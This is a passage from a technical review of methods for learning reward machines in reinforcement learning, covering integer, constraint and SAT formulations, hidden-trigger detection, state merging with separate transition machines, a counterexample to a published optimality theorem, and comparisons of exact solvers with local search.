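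$$x_{\text{parent}(n),u} + x_{n,u'} - 1 \;\le\; d_{u,\sigma,u'}$$

ties them together. If the machine is in $u$ at the parent and in $u'$ at the node, the left side is 1, so the corresponding transition must exist.

The model also has to compute the score, which contains the logarithm of a set's size and is therefore not linear. Toro Icarte and colleagues get around this with three more groups of variables:

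- $p_{u,\sigma,\sigma'}$ is 1 if $\sigma'$ belongs to the set $N(u,\sigma)$ of possible next labels.
- $y_{u,\sigma,m}$ is 1 if that set has exactly $m$ members.
- $z_n$ is the cost at node $n$, and the solver minimizes the sum of $w_n z_n$ over the nodes.

Since $m$ only takes whole values, the model can use $\ln 1, \ln 2, \ln 3, \ldots$ as fixed coefficients:

$$z_n \;\ge\; \sum_{m=1}^{K} y_{u,\sigma,m} \ln m \;-\; (1 - x_{n,u}) \ln K$$

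This constraint applies to every machine state $u$, but it should matter only for the state the machine is in. Suppose $K$ is 9 and the machine is in $u_1$, where five labels can follow. For $u_1$ the last term is zero, so the cost must be at least $\ln 5 = 1.61$. For another state with three possible labels, the right side is $\ln 3 - \ln 9 = -1.10$, so the constraint has no effect because costs cannot be negative. Toro Icarte and colleagues set $K$ to $2^{|\Sigma|}$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of labels. Setting $K$ to $|\Sigma|$ would be large enough, because a set of next labels cannot have more members than there are labels.

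To prove optimality, such a solver relaxes the problem by letting the variables take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the score. It then splits the problem into cases and discards any case whose bound is no better than the best machine found so far. The first bound is very weak here because, with ten states and nine labels, the relaxed problem can assign one-tenth of every node except the root to each state, and the constraints then allow a total score of zero. A solver can tighten this bound, but it still has to fix many variables before it can discard many cases.

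The second model uses constraint programming, which allows a variable to serve as an index. The solver chooses only the transition table, with one entry $d_{u,\sigma}$ for each pair of state and label. Everything else follows from it. The machine state at a node, for example, is the table entry for the parent's machine state and the node's label:

$$x_n = d_{x_{\text{parent}(n)},\,\sigma_n}$$

For a million steps of the cookie task, which compress to about 49,000 labels, a ten-state machine has 90 such entries. The linear model needs roughly half a million variables for this problem, most of them to record the machine state at each node. Neither model is easy to solve. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that exact methods can prove optimality for small to medium problems but struggle with large ones. In their tests, the exact models did best on the smallest training sets and the local searches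 did best on the largest.

When a solver can prove that its machine is optimal, no machine within the size limit predicts the recorded labels better. If an agent using that machine still performs poorly, the cause must be the data, the labels, the size limit, the criterion or the policy learning, not a failed search.

### Finding triggers without labels

All the methods so far need a given labelling function. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) removes this requirement with an integer program that takes environment states, actions and rewards directly as input. Like JIRP, the method addresses rewards that depend on the past in an environment the agent fully observes.

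The program starts from reward conflicts, which occur when the same step earns different rewards on different occasions. For example, an agent steps from the corridor into the office and earns nothing, then later makes the same move while carrying coffee and earns 1. Because the step is the same, the machine must have been in a different state each time.

For every recorded step, the program chooses a machine state before the step and one after it. With $K$ states there are $K^2$ such pairs, each with its own yes-or-no variable. The constraints are as follows:

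- Each step gets exactly one pair, and each trace begins in the initial state.
- The state after one step is the state before the next.
- If the same step occurs twice in the same machine state, it leads to the same next state both times.
- If it also has the same next state, it earns the same reward.

The last constraint resolves the conflicts. Among all solutions, the solver picks one with the fewest steps that change the machine's state. Hyde and Santos call these steps hidden triggers. In the office, stepping onto the coffee square would be a hidden trigger. The program starts with two states and adds another whenever the solver proves that no solution exists.

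A few traces can support a wrong trigger, such as a square that the agent happened to cross only on its way back from the coffee machine. As in JIRP, the agent learns a policy with the current machine and adds a trace to the data when the rewards contradict that machine. On four office tasks, with ten trials each, agents learned to act optimally, and the solver needed only about 4 to 44 traces. Total solving time ranged from a tenth of a second to more than three hours.

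Intermediate rewards can make the problem much easier. In a second environment, the agent cooks, eats and leaves. The reward for cooking is -0.1 the first time and -0.3 the second, and eating a well-cooked meal earns more than eating an undercooked one. Because the cooking rewards differ, the machine must already track how long the agent has cooked, which also accounts for the different rewards for eating. The solver needed about six traces, but about 22 when Hyde and Santos moved all rewards to the end of the episode. On a harder version with washing up, it found no stable solution in over 27 hours after they moved the rewards.

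To save time, Hyde and Santos also exclude machines that return to a state after leaving it. A repeating task then needs new states for each round, and the result is a smallest machine only among those without such loops. Their method also assumes discrete environment states and deterministic rewards.

The problem with hidden state remains even without the labelling function. In the cookie task, the agent sees the cookie before eating it, and reaching the cookie always earns a reward of 1. The rewards never conflict, so the program would never add a second machine state.

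### Inferring a machine from an expert's behavior

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses SAT solvers to infer a reward machine from the behavior of an optimal expert. The environment is fully observable. "Partially observed" refers to the data about the policy, which include the environment states, the labels and the actions, but not the rewards or the expert's machine state.

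Their method relies on the expert choosing its actions based on the environment state and the machine state. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, the machine must have been in different states. Suppose an expert patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order. On a certain square in room A, it heads for room B if it has only been in A, and for room C if it has already been to B. So the label sequences "A" and "A, B, A" must lead to different machine states.

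Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. Their formula has a table of Boolean variables for each label, showing which state leads to which. Multiplying the tables along a label sequence gives the state at its end, and each negative example requires its two sequences to end in different states. A single negative example therefore rules out the one-state machine.

The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the method from a known policy to recorded demonstrations. Its examples include a robotic arm and data from experiments with mice.

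In April 2026, Shehab and colleagues also removed the need for known labels. Their solver assigns a label to each environment state, so it infers the labelling function and the machine's transitions together. They prove that histories longer than $|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$ cannot rule out any further solutions, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the maximum number of machine states. For the patrol task on a grid of 16 squares with at most four machine states, this length is 256.

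In practice, histories of length 9 were enough to recover the true machine and labels, apart from the names of states and labels. But they produced 414 million negative examples, about 25 gigabytes of data, and the solver used only a sample. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a version that chooses its examples. It collects machines that are still possible and looks for two histories that lead to the same state in about half of them and to different states in the rest. The expert's behavior after these histories can eliminate up to half of the candidates. This version needed about 292,000 negative examples and found the right solutions in 29 of 30 trials by length 13, while random queries still left 378 candidates on average.

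These results assume that one knows how likely the expert is to take each action after every history up to the chosen length. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundational step and leave finite data and larger environments to future research.

They also distinguish two reasons why an agent may need memory: it cannot see the full state, or its task depends on what it has already done. Their 2026 paper addresses only the second, and they suggest connecting it to POMDP research. An expert's behavior could also reveal what an agent needs to remember when it cannot see the full state. In the cookie task, an expert in the hallway would go to the orange room after eating a cookie and to the green room after finding the blue room empty, so the two histories would have to lead to different machine states. But the expert must already have the memory that the agent is trying to learn.

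## Whether the best-scoring machine is the right memory

Choosing the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards can leave the agent without a memory, as in the cookie task. The predictive objective avoids this problem, but it does not always give a perfect machine the best score and can give it to a machine that lacks the memory the agent needs.

### A perfect machine with a poor score

Toro Icarte and colleagues state in Theorem 6 of their 2021 study that any perfect machine with at most $u_{\max}$ states minimizes the predictive objective if the data are unlimited and come from an agent that always takes each action with a probability above some fixed $\epsilon$. Their 2019 paper contains the same theorem, word for word.

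A counterexample that does not come from their papers shows that the theorem is false as worded. In it, an environment cycles through four situations in a fixed order, whatever the agent does. The agent always sees which situation it is in, but the first and third have the same label.

| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label** | a | b | a | c |
| **Next label** | b | a | c | a |

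Nothing is hidden, so the current observation is enough to predict the next one, and a machine with a single state is perfect. But the score uses only the label and the machine state. Both b and c can follow a, so each a adds $\ln 2$ to the one-state machine's score. Over a million steps, half of them labelled a, its score is about 346,600.

A two-state machine can move to $u_1$ on b, return to $u_0$ on c, and stay where it is on a. In $u_0$ only b can follow a, and in $u_1$ only c can. Every set of possible next labels has one member, so the score is 0. If the size limit allows two states, the perfect one-state machine is not optimal, however much data there is.

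The error is in the last step of the proof. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that a perfect machine must have the smallest possible sets because it makes perfect predictions from the observation, machine state and action. However, the sets used in the score are based on the *label* and machine state, so the score doesn't distinguish between observations that share a label, even when the agent can. A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues could not follow the last sentence of the proof sketch and suspected "some discrepancy" between the definition of a perfect machine and the objective, which the counterexample confirms.

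The theorem does hold with the added condition that whenever two observations can occur with the same label in the same machine state, the same labels can follow both. A perfect machine's sets then contain only labels that could follow the history so far, and no machine can have smaller sets. Giving every observation its own label would satisfy the condition but would remove the main advantage of labels when the observations are images.

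The cookie task violates this condition if the traces are not compressed. All hallway squares have the label "hallway", although the agent sees which square it is on. An agent that has just left the orange room is still next to its door, so the next label can only be "hallway" or "orange". The perfect four-state machine allows six labels after "hallway" in $u_1$, including the four for the green and blue rooms with and without a cookie. A six-state machine could score better, with one extra state for "pressed the button and still in the orange room" and another for the first step outside. Compression removes this advantage because it turns the whole stay in the hallway into one label, which any room can follow.

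When a learned machine scores better than a perfect handmade one, as some did in 2019, the traces may be incomplete, or the learned machine may be tracking something the agent can already see.

### When there are too few states

The extra state in the four-situation cycle does no harm, because the two-state machine is also perfect. An extra state can do harm when the size limit is tight. Suppose the agent takes a first step in a waiting room, and then a light turns red or green at random. The agent then goes through the cycle. After each round, it repeats the cycle with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a fork. A prize worth 1 is on the left if the light was red and on the right if it was green. The labels report the color of the light, the four situations as before, the fork, and finally which side the agent chose and whether it found the prize.

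With a limit of two states, a machine can store the color of the light. This machine is perfect because the agent can see everything else, and it lets the agent find the prize every time. Another two-state machine tracks the cycle instead. An average episode has ten rounds, which gives these costs:

| Current label | Steps per episode | Cost if the machine stores the color | Cost if it tracks the cycle |
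|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting room | 1 | $\ln 2$ | $\ln 2$ |
| a | 20 | $20 \ln 2$ | 0 |
| c | 10 | $10 \ln 2$ | $10 \ln 2$ |
| Fork | 1 | $\ln 2$ | $2 \ln 2$ |
| **Total** | | **22.2** | **9.0** |

The machine that tracks the cycle scores far better, but its agent has to guess at the fork and finds the prize only half the time. No two-state machine can avoid this trade-off. To remember the color, a machine must be in different states after red and after green at every step, which leaves no state free to distinguish the two situations labeled a. An exact solver would therefore return a machine that forgets the color and prove that its score is optimal, even though a perfect machine of the same size exists.

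With four states, a machine can both store the color and track the cycle, and the best-scoring machine then supports an optimal policy. Allowing more states therefore helps protect against this failure, but it makes the search harder.

### What the sets leave out

The same reviewer panel asked in 2019 when possible labels would be a poor substitute for full predictions. The hidden-force task in the 2021 study by Toro Icarte and colleagues is one such case, and raising the size limit does not solve the problem there.

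The agent should press the button to turn off the force before going for the cookie. But the force only makes reaching the cookie less likely, not impossible, so the same labels can follow in both states of the perfect machine. Remembering whether the force is on therefore does not improve the score, and the search does not favor the perfect machine over one that doesn't track the force.

An example with invented numbers shows what information the score discards. Suppose the agent is on the square just below the cookie and picks one of four moves at random, and "up" succeeds 10% of the time with the force on and 90% with it off.

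| Force | Steps | Agent eats the cookie | Agent doesn't eat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1,000 | 25 | 975 |
| Off | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |

Both outcomes are possible in each row, so the predictive objective is $2{,}000 \ln 2 = 1{,}386$ with or without a memory of the force. If the score used the observed frequencies, a machine without that memory would predict eating with a probability of 12.5% and have a loss of about 754. A machine with it would predict 2.5% or 22.5% and have a loss of about 650. The difference of about 103 is strong evidence for the second state. But a frequency-based score also needs a complexity penalty, such as Hutter's, because splitting a state will nearly always improve the fit slightly by chance.

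Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude from this example that the conditions in their objective are necessary but not sufficient for a perfect machine. The four-situation cycle shows that, in the form the score uses, the conditions aren't necessary either.

The sets also ignore which action the agent took. In the fork task, suppose the final label is just "prize" or "no prize". Either label can follow either light color, because the agent may go left or right. Remembering the color then no longer improves the score, although it still doubles the agent's reward. Including the chosen side in the label fixes this, but someone has to realize that the side matters.

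### Memory for transitions and memory for rewards

The sets also omit rewards. This matters in the task by Wu and colleagues in which the agent needs a key to enter the locked room with the toilet, and earns a reward only if it sits on the sofa afterwards.

Each label names the object in the current area. The agent can receive the label "toilet" only after fetching the key, so the predictive objective favors a machine that records whether the agent has fetched the key. But reaching the toilet changes only the reward for sitting down, not which labels can follow. A two-state machine can therefore get the best possible score without recording whether the agent has reached the toilet. The smallest reward machine has the opposite problem, since it records whether the agent has reached the toilet but not whether it has fetched the key.

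| What has happened when the agent is in the corridor | Where it should go | Smallest reward machine | Smallest machine with the best predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't have the key | Room with the key | Toilet not reached | No key |
| It has the key but hasn't reached the toilet | Locked room | Toilet not reached | Has key |
| It has reached the toilet | Sofa | Toilet reached | Has key |

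Each machine confuses two situations in which the agent should do different things. Adding the reward to the labels would give the predictive objective a reason to remember the toilet as well. Wu and colleagues instead infer two machines, a reward machine and a *transition machine*. Both read labels and change state in the same way, but they have different outputs:

$$\delta_R : U \times O \times A \to \mathbb{R} \qquad\qquad \delta_P : Q \times O \times A \to O$$

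The reward machine, with states $U$, predicts the reward for an action, and the transition machine, with states $Q$, predicts the next observation. In this task, each needs only two states. The agent learns a policy over triples $(o,u,q)$ of observation, reward machine state and transition machine state.

Wu and colleagues call a machine *resolvent* if its output is correct for every action after every history that can occur, and they look for the smallest resolvent machine of each kind. Together, the two machines satisfy the definition of a perfect reward machine, because the pair $(u,q)$, with the current observation and action, determines both the next observation and the reward. By Theorem 5, an optimal policy over the triples is optimal for the task. Minimizing size is safe here because one of the machines has to account for everything the agent sees.

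The transition machine also avoids two of the problems with sets of labels. It takes the full observation as input, so one state is enough for the four-situation cycle. It also takes the action as input, so it would not confuse going left with going right.

### Inferring the machines by merging states

The two machines have the same structure apart from their outputs, so Wu and colleagues infer both with the same algorithm, DB-RPNI. It adapts RPNI, a 1992 method for inferring automata, and works as follows:

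1. Build a tree with one node for each sequence of labels that begins a trace. At each node, record the output for every pair of observation and action that occurred there.
2. Make the root the first state of the machine.
3. Take a node that a label reaches directly from an accepted state, and try to merge it with each accepted state in turn. A merger fails if the two record different outputs for the same observation and action. It also fails if it forces a later pair of nodes together that conflict in this way.
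4. If every merger fails, accept the node as a new state. Continue until no nodes are left.

In the key task, going up from the corridor leaves the agent in the corridor before it has the key and takes it into the locked room afterwards. The node after "key" therefore conflicts with the root and becomes a second state of the transition machine. Visiting the sofa doesn't change where the agent can go, so the node after "sofa" doesn't conflict with the root and merges with it.

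This works only if the traces contain the evidence. If the agent never tried the locked door without the key, the algorithm could merge the node after "key" with the root, producing a one-state transition machine that fits all the traces but predicts that the door is always open.

Wu and colleagues guarantee the smallest resolvent machine if the traces are *structure complete*, which requires three things:

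- The traces visit every state of the true machine.
- They use every one of its transitions.
- If two beginnings of traces lead to different states, the traces contain evidence that these states give different outputs for the same observation and action.

The third condition is the most demanding. Wu and colleagues point out that structure completeness is sufficient but not necessary, because the algorithm needs only enough evidence to block wrong mergers. But a user who doesn't know the true machine can't check either condition from the traces alone.

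With structure-complete traces, the running time is $O(|U| \cdot |L| \cdot T \cdot F)$, where $|U|$ is the number of states in the true machine, $|L|$ the number of labels, $T$ the number of nodes in the tree, and $F$ the maximum number of recorded outputs per node. Without this condition, the bound rises to $O(T^3 F)$.

Two preprocessing steps shrink the problem. The first removes observation-action pairs that always have the same output, because they can't help distinguish states. The second removes labels that the user knows never change the machine's state, such as "no event", and adds them back at the end as self-loops. Like trace compression, the second step relies on an assumption about the task, and "no event" can't be removed safely if the passage of time matters.

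The algorithm infers the transition machine first and uses it to simplify the reward machine. Suppose the agent in the key task earned its reward as soon as it entered the locked room. Going up from the corridor would then sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, so a reward machine on its own would need to track whether the agent has the key. The transition machine already tracks this, so Wu and colleagues attach its state to each observation before they infer the reward machine. "In the corridor with the key" and "in the corridor without it" become different observations, and the reward machine needs only one state.

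### Timings and the large grid

Wu and colleagues compared their method with two others that infer automata from fixed traces. One is the integer program by Hyde and Santos. The other, by Abate and colleagues (2023), estimates a hidden Markov model (a probabilistic model of a sequence with unobserved states) and derives an automaton from it. The traces came from a random agent on three small grids, where the task had three, four or five phases.

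| Grid | Traces | Average steps per trace | State merging | Integer program | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 275 | 26.7 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104.0 s |
| 4 × 4 | 500 | 124.4 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 × 5 | 6,000 | 257.6 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

On the 4 × 4 grid, state merging was more than a thousand times as fast as either alternative. The programming language doesn't explain the gap, since the core of the hidden Markov method was written in C++ and the other two programs were in Python. But Wu and colleagues measured only inference time, and they chose tasks with a reward pattern that the hidden Markov method can handle. The timings are good evidence that state merging is fast, but they don't show whether a separate transition machine gives an agent a better memory.

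The second experiment used a randomly generated 25 × 25 grid with five labeled positions. A seven-state transition machine determined which of these positions the agent could enter, and a three-state reward machine determined the rewards there. Wu and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 and 10,000 traces of about 225 steps each, then repeated the runs with parts of the method removed.

| Version | States with 1,000 traces (transition, reward) | Time | States with 10,000 traces (transition, reward) | Time |
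|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7, 2 | 412 s | 7, 2 | 4,175 s |
| Transition state not attached to observations | 7, 218 | 26,977 s | 7, 15 | 4,253 s |
| Constant outputs kept | 7, 2 | 3,176 s | 7, 2 | 30,396 s |
| Labels without effect kept | more than 250, none inferred | over 48 hours | 8, 2 | 65,728 s |

The full method found a transition machine of the right size even with the smaller set of traces. Its reward machine had two states instead of three, probably because one of the original three was the end of the task, after which there is nothing left to predict. (In their text, Wu and colleagues give three states for the full method, but their table of results lists two.)

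Without the transition machine, the reward machine needed 15 states even with 10,000 traces. The two separate machines have $7 \times 2 = 14$ combinations of states, so the larger reward machine apparently had to store most of what the transition machine stored. With only 1,000 traces, it had 218 states because the smaller set didn't contain enough evidence for the correct mergers.

The last row shows how much the method depends on knowing in advance which labels have no effect. Without that knowledge, the method learned a transition machine with eight states, one more than the true machine, even from 10,000 traces. Structure-complete traces would have produced the smallest machine, so these traces were not structure complete for the unsimplified problem.

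Wu and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on this grid, and it converged to an optimal policy within 1,500 episodes, so the two inferred machines gave it enough memory. But they didn't train an agent with only the reward machine or with the 15-state machine, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separation contributed.

### The restriction to deterministic tasks

The method requires a fixed starting state and actions that always have the same effect in the same environment state, so it can't be applied to any of the three tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues used.

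A failed action causes two problems for state merging. Suppose the agent tries to step from the corridor into the sofa's room and fails. If the same node of the tree already contains a successful attempt, the later outcome overwrites the earlier one, because the program stores only one output for each observation and action. If the success is at another node, the two outcomes conflict and block a correct merge. The machine then has extra states that reflect chance failures rather than anything worth remembering.

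Wu and colleagues suggest using probabilistic automata to extend their approach to random environments. The transition machine would then have to predict a distribution over observations, and two nodes would conflict only if their observation frequencies differed by more than chance could explain. Such a test could detect the hidden force, but it would need far more data than a test in which a single contradiction is enough to establish a conflict.

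### An experiment to decide between one machine and two

Comparing Wu and colleagues' two machines with Toro Icarte and colleagues' single machine would not settle whether using two machines helps, because the methods also differ in their criterion and search. A fair test needs a third method that uses state merging to infer a single machine that outputs the next observation and reward as a pair. Wu and colleagues' algorithm could do this without major changes, since it accepts any set of outputs.

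In deterministic tasks, the experiment would give all three methods the same traces and labels and train the same Q-learning agent with each resulting memory. Comparing the two versions of state merging would show the effect of separation. Comparing the single merged machine with the one from local search would show the combined effect of the criterion and the search. Running local search again with rewards, actions and chosen sides in the labels would show how much of that effect comes from missing information. The experiment would mainly measure the agent's reward and the number of traces each method needs to reach it.

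The tasks should vary in how closely the two kinds of memory are related. In the key task, the agent can't reach the toilet without the key, so only three of the four combinations of states can occur, and a single machine needs three states. Separation should make little difference there. In a task with seven transition states and seven reward states that vary independently, a single machine needs 49 states, while two separate machines need 14 in total. If separation is useful, the two machines should need far fewer traces than the single machine. The agent would still have to learn what to do in all 49 combinations, so separation could make the memory easier to infer without making the policy easier to learn.

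## Computing cost and solution quality

In their 2021 study, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave two exact solvers and two local searches the same traces, predictive objective and time limit. Only the search method differed, so the results show how exact solvers compare with local search when time is limited. The exact solvers found better machines when there was little data, but local search did better when there was a lot. Another group later timed local search against SAT-based inference, but on tasks that the agent fully observes and with a different criterion for each method.

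### Four solvers, one objective

The four-solver comparison used the cookie, symbol and two-keys tasks. For each task, an agent acting at random recorded 20 training sets, five each of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps. For each set, every solver had to find a machine with at most five states and then one with at most ten, which makes 120 problems. Each solver had ten minutes per problem on 62 processor cores.

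Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the mixed integer program on Gurobi and the constraint program on IBM's CP Optimizer, both of which they describe as sophisticated state-of-the-art solvers. Their local searches were simple Python programs. The table shows how often each method's machine was the best of the four. Ties count for every method involved, so the totals add up to more than 120.

| Steps in the training set | Mixed integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
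|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (30 problems) | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 (30 problems) | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 (30 problems) | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 (30 problems) | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| **All 120 problems** | **38** | **60** | **85** | **28** |
| **Mean score (lower is better)** | **9,732.7** | **7,900.3** | **7,251.8** | **7,325.2** |

On the largest sets, local search with restarts found the best machine every time. Constraint programming matched it four times, all in the symbol task with a limit of five states. The two-keys task with the same limit shows how the lead changes hands:

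| Steps | Labels after compression | Mixed integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 | **6.9** | **6.9** | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 378 | 196.5 | **176.7** | 176.9 | 180.7 |
| 100,000 | 3,690 | 3,713.2 | 2,364.7 | **2,349.6** | 2,391.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 37,923 | 38,875.3 | 29,379.9 | **24,397.0** | 24,762.1 |

On sets of 10,000 steps, constraint programming and local search score almost the same. At a million steps, where a lower score is still better, the constraint program's score is 20% higher than local search's, and the mixed integer program's is 59% higher. When the state limit is higher, local search overtakes the other methods on smaller sets. With a limit of ten states, it found the best machine on all five two-keys sets of 10,000 steps.

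Comparing the two state limits shows how far the exact solvers were from an optimum. A limit of ten states also allows every machine with five, so raising the limit cannot worsen the best possible score. Yet on the largest cookie sets, the constraint program's mean score worsened from 28,226 with five states to 28,367 with ten, because the larger search space left it further from finishing.

### What the small sets measure

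Local search's mean score is about 8% better than constraint programming's, but larger training sets count more in the mean because their scores have more terms. Sets of a million steps contribute about 90% of each method's mean, and sets of 1,000 steps contribute less than 0.1%. Local search is about 1% worse by the geometric mean of the ratios between the two methods' scores, which gives equal weight to every combination of task, state limit and training-set size.

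Equal weights wouldn't summarize the results any better, though, because a win on the smallest sets means little. In the cookie task, a set of 1,000 steps covers a fifth of one episode and compresses to about 59 labels. A machine with ten states can memorize much of such a short sequence.

Converting the scores to an average number of possible next labels makes this visible. For the cookie task with ten states, the best mean score of any method corresponds to these averages:

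| Steps in the training set | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible next labels (geometric mean)** | 1.12 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.72 |

With 1,000 steps, the best machines leave almost no uncertainty about what comes next. But the cookie appears in a random room and the agent moves at random, so much of what comes next is uncertain, and the average settles at about 1.7 once there is enough data. The near-perfect predictions on the smallest sets must therefore come largely from coincidences in those 59 labels, and fitting those coincidences better does not make a machine a better memory.

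Local search did poorly on these sets, with a mean score of 9.6 against 6.5 for the mixed integer program. A likely reason is that memorizing a sequence requires many specific transitions at once, which are hard to find by changing one transition at a time. The search can't have been short of time, because its 100 steps on a million experiences take less than 2.5 minutes, and here it had ten minutes and about 800 times fewer labels to process.

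The larger sets are also closer in size to what an agent would use. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the agent took 200,000 random steps before the first search, which would compress to nearly 10,000 labels in the cookie task. This is between the two largest sizes in the comparison, where local search with restarts was clearly ahead.

### Restarts and tabu search

Local search with restarts also beat tabu search overall. Across the 24 combinations of task, state limit and set size, it had the better mean score in 17, tabu search did in 5, and they tied in 2. All five of tabu search's wins came on the smaller sets, those of 1,000 or 10,000 steps.

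The differences were mostly small. On the sets of a million steps, tabu search's mean score was at most 2.4% higher (worse) than that of local search with restarts. This largest gap was in the cookie task with a limit of ten states, where tabu search scored 27,092, compared with 26,833 with a limit of five. Local search with restarts scored about 26,462 with either limit, which makes sense because four states are enough for a perfect machine in this task. Tabu search could have found the same good machines but didn't do so reliably. This fits the earlier suspicion that, with a list of only 100 machines, it hardly ever restarted and so depended heavily on where it began.

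Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that restarting is the better strategy "in these domains", and their evidence supports no broader claim. They tested only one version of tabu search, with one list length and a list that stored complete machines. A version that forbids recently changed transitions might do better.

### Limits of the comparison

The comparison didn't include a SAT solver, so it can't show how well SAT-based inference would perform. A SAT solver determines only whether a formula can be satisfied, but the predictive objective requires finding the lowest score. A MaxSAT solver would be the natural candidate, since it satisfies all of a formula's mandatory constraints while maximizing the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies.

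The comparison also used only one time limit. An exact solver that is behind after ten minutes may be ahead after ten hours, and one with an equal score may have found its machine in the first few seconds. Recording scores throughout each run would have shown both. For the large sets, the published results also give no lower bound on the score, so they show that local search beat the other methods but not how close it came to the best possible machine.

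A problem's formulation can matter as much as the choice of solver, and the mixed integer model could be improved. Its limit on the size of each set of next labels is needlessly high, so with ten states and nine labels it has 46,080 variables for these sizes, where 810 would be enough. It also has no constraint to exclude machines that differ only in the names of their states, so a solver that doesn't detect this equivalence may have to rule out each one separately. Better models might narrow the gap, though the constraint program doesn't have the first problem and still fell behind.

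The local searches are random, so Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each five times per problem and reported the average score. This slightly disadvantages the local searches, because a user would keep the best of the five machines, which can't be worse than the average. If the count of wins also used averages, one poor run was enough to turn a tie into a loss. But five runs take five times as long, and an average doesn't show how bad an unlucky run can be.

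### Timings on a crafting task

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) compared local search with methods that look for the smallest machine. Its main tasks take place in a grid world where an agent crafts objects by visiting locations in the right order. The agent sees the whole grid, but not how much of the task it has completed. In the simplest task in this comparison, the agent must make a bucket, which takes two events, and then reach a third location to fill it with milk.

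They tested four methods for learning an ordinary reward machine:

- Their own learner describes the transitions as logical rules and uses a logic-programming system to find the smallest machine that classifies the traces correctly.
- JIRP looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list the 2020 version they used as a SAT-based method, unlike the state-merging heuristic in the 2019 experiments.
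- The 2019 method by Toro Icarte and colleagues searches for the machine that best predicts the next label.
- DeepSynth, which Hasanbeig and colleagues published in 2021, also builds an automaton that predicts the next label, but does so by program synthesis.

| Method | Mean learning time | States | Transitions between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-based learner | 3.2 s | 4 | 3 |
| JIRP | 17.1 s | 4 | 3 |
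| DeepSynth | 325.6 s | 13.4 | 93.2 |
| Local search on the predictive objective | 347.5 s | 4 | 14 |

JIRP was about 20 times as fast as local search and found exactly the machine one would draw by hand, a chain of three events. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues helped local search by setting its state limit to the size of the smallest correct machine, which a user wouldn't normally know. The machine it found used all four states but connected them with 14 transitions instead of three, so its states can't simply record how far the agent has got.

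The running times are less informative than the learned reward machines. An exact solver stops when it has found a smallest machine, but local search continues until it reaches its step or time limit, so part of the 347.5 seconds reflects how that limit was set. The timed runs also used ordinary desktop processors, while Toro Icarte and colleagues scored neighbors on 62 workers in parallel. The training traces differed too, since the logic-based learner began with the ten shortest successful traces it had collected, while the other three methods received traces from random walks.

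The logic-based learner also excludes machines that can return to a state after leaving it, which speeds up the search. This restriction does no harm in a task that ends when the milk is in the bucket, but it would rule out the machine needed for the cookie task, which has to return to "no cookie" after each cookie.

On a harder crafting task with a limit of eight states, local search finished all five runs, taking 2,261 seconds on average, and returned machines with about 31 transitions. JIRP appears to have completed no run on that task within the two-hour limit. Local search can return a machine at any time, however large the problem, whereas JIRP, which is SAT-based, returns nothing until it finds a machine that fits. However, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues did not consider the machines that local search returned informative.

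### Overfitting and overgeneralization

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues argue that both predictive methods overfit. In their grids, the agent can walk over any object at any time, so the events don't depend on one another. Making a bucket changes what the agent should do next but not which label can come next. A machine that tracks progress on the task therefore predicts no better than one that doesn't, so the predictive objective doesn't favor it.

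The search still lowers the score, because any machine can exploit chance patterns in limited data. Suppose there are ten objects and the agent has walked away from the tree nine times, each time reaching one of the other nine objects at random. On average, it reaches about 5.9 different objects. If the machine splits these nine occasions evenly among three states according to something irrelevant, such as whether the agent passed a rock earlier, each state covers three occasions and an average of about 2.7 different objects.

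| Visits to the tree | Labels that follow, with one state | Labels that follow, with three states | Approximate score with one state | Approximate score with three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| 900 | 9 | 9 | 1,978 | 1,978 |

The irrelevant distinction cuts the score almost in half with nine visits but makes no difference with 900, because by then every object has followed the tree in every state. More data therefore removes this kind of overfitting, as it did in the cookie task. But the score still doesn't reward progress, so the search has to choose among machines that predict equally well, most of which don't track the task.

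Some of the extra transitions may instead help the machine identify which grid the agent is in. The experiments used ten different random grids, and objects near each other tend to follow each other in the traces. A machine could therefore use the first few labels of an episode to narrow down the grid and predict later labels. This information would be real, but useless to an agent that can see the grid.

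If the labels included the reward, as suggested earlier, a machine that tracks the bucket could tell whether reaching the milk will earn a reward. After the agent leaves the tree, the machine would allow nine labels instead of ten. This saves $\ln(10/9) \approx 0.11$ per step. The signal is weak, but it grows with the data, while the advantage of chance patterns disappears.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also concede that methods looking for the smallest machine can have the opposite problem, overgeneralization, when events do depend on one another. Traces show only what happened, so a learner gets no examples of what is impossible. For example, the one-state cookie machine allows the agent to press the button and then find both rooms empty, which can never happen, because no recorded reward contradicts it.

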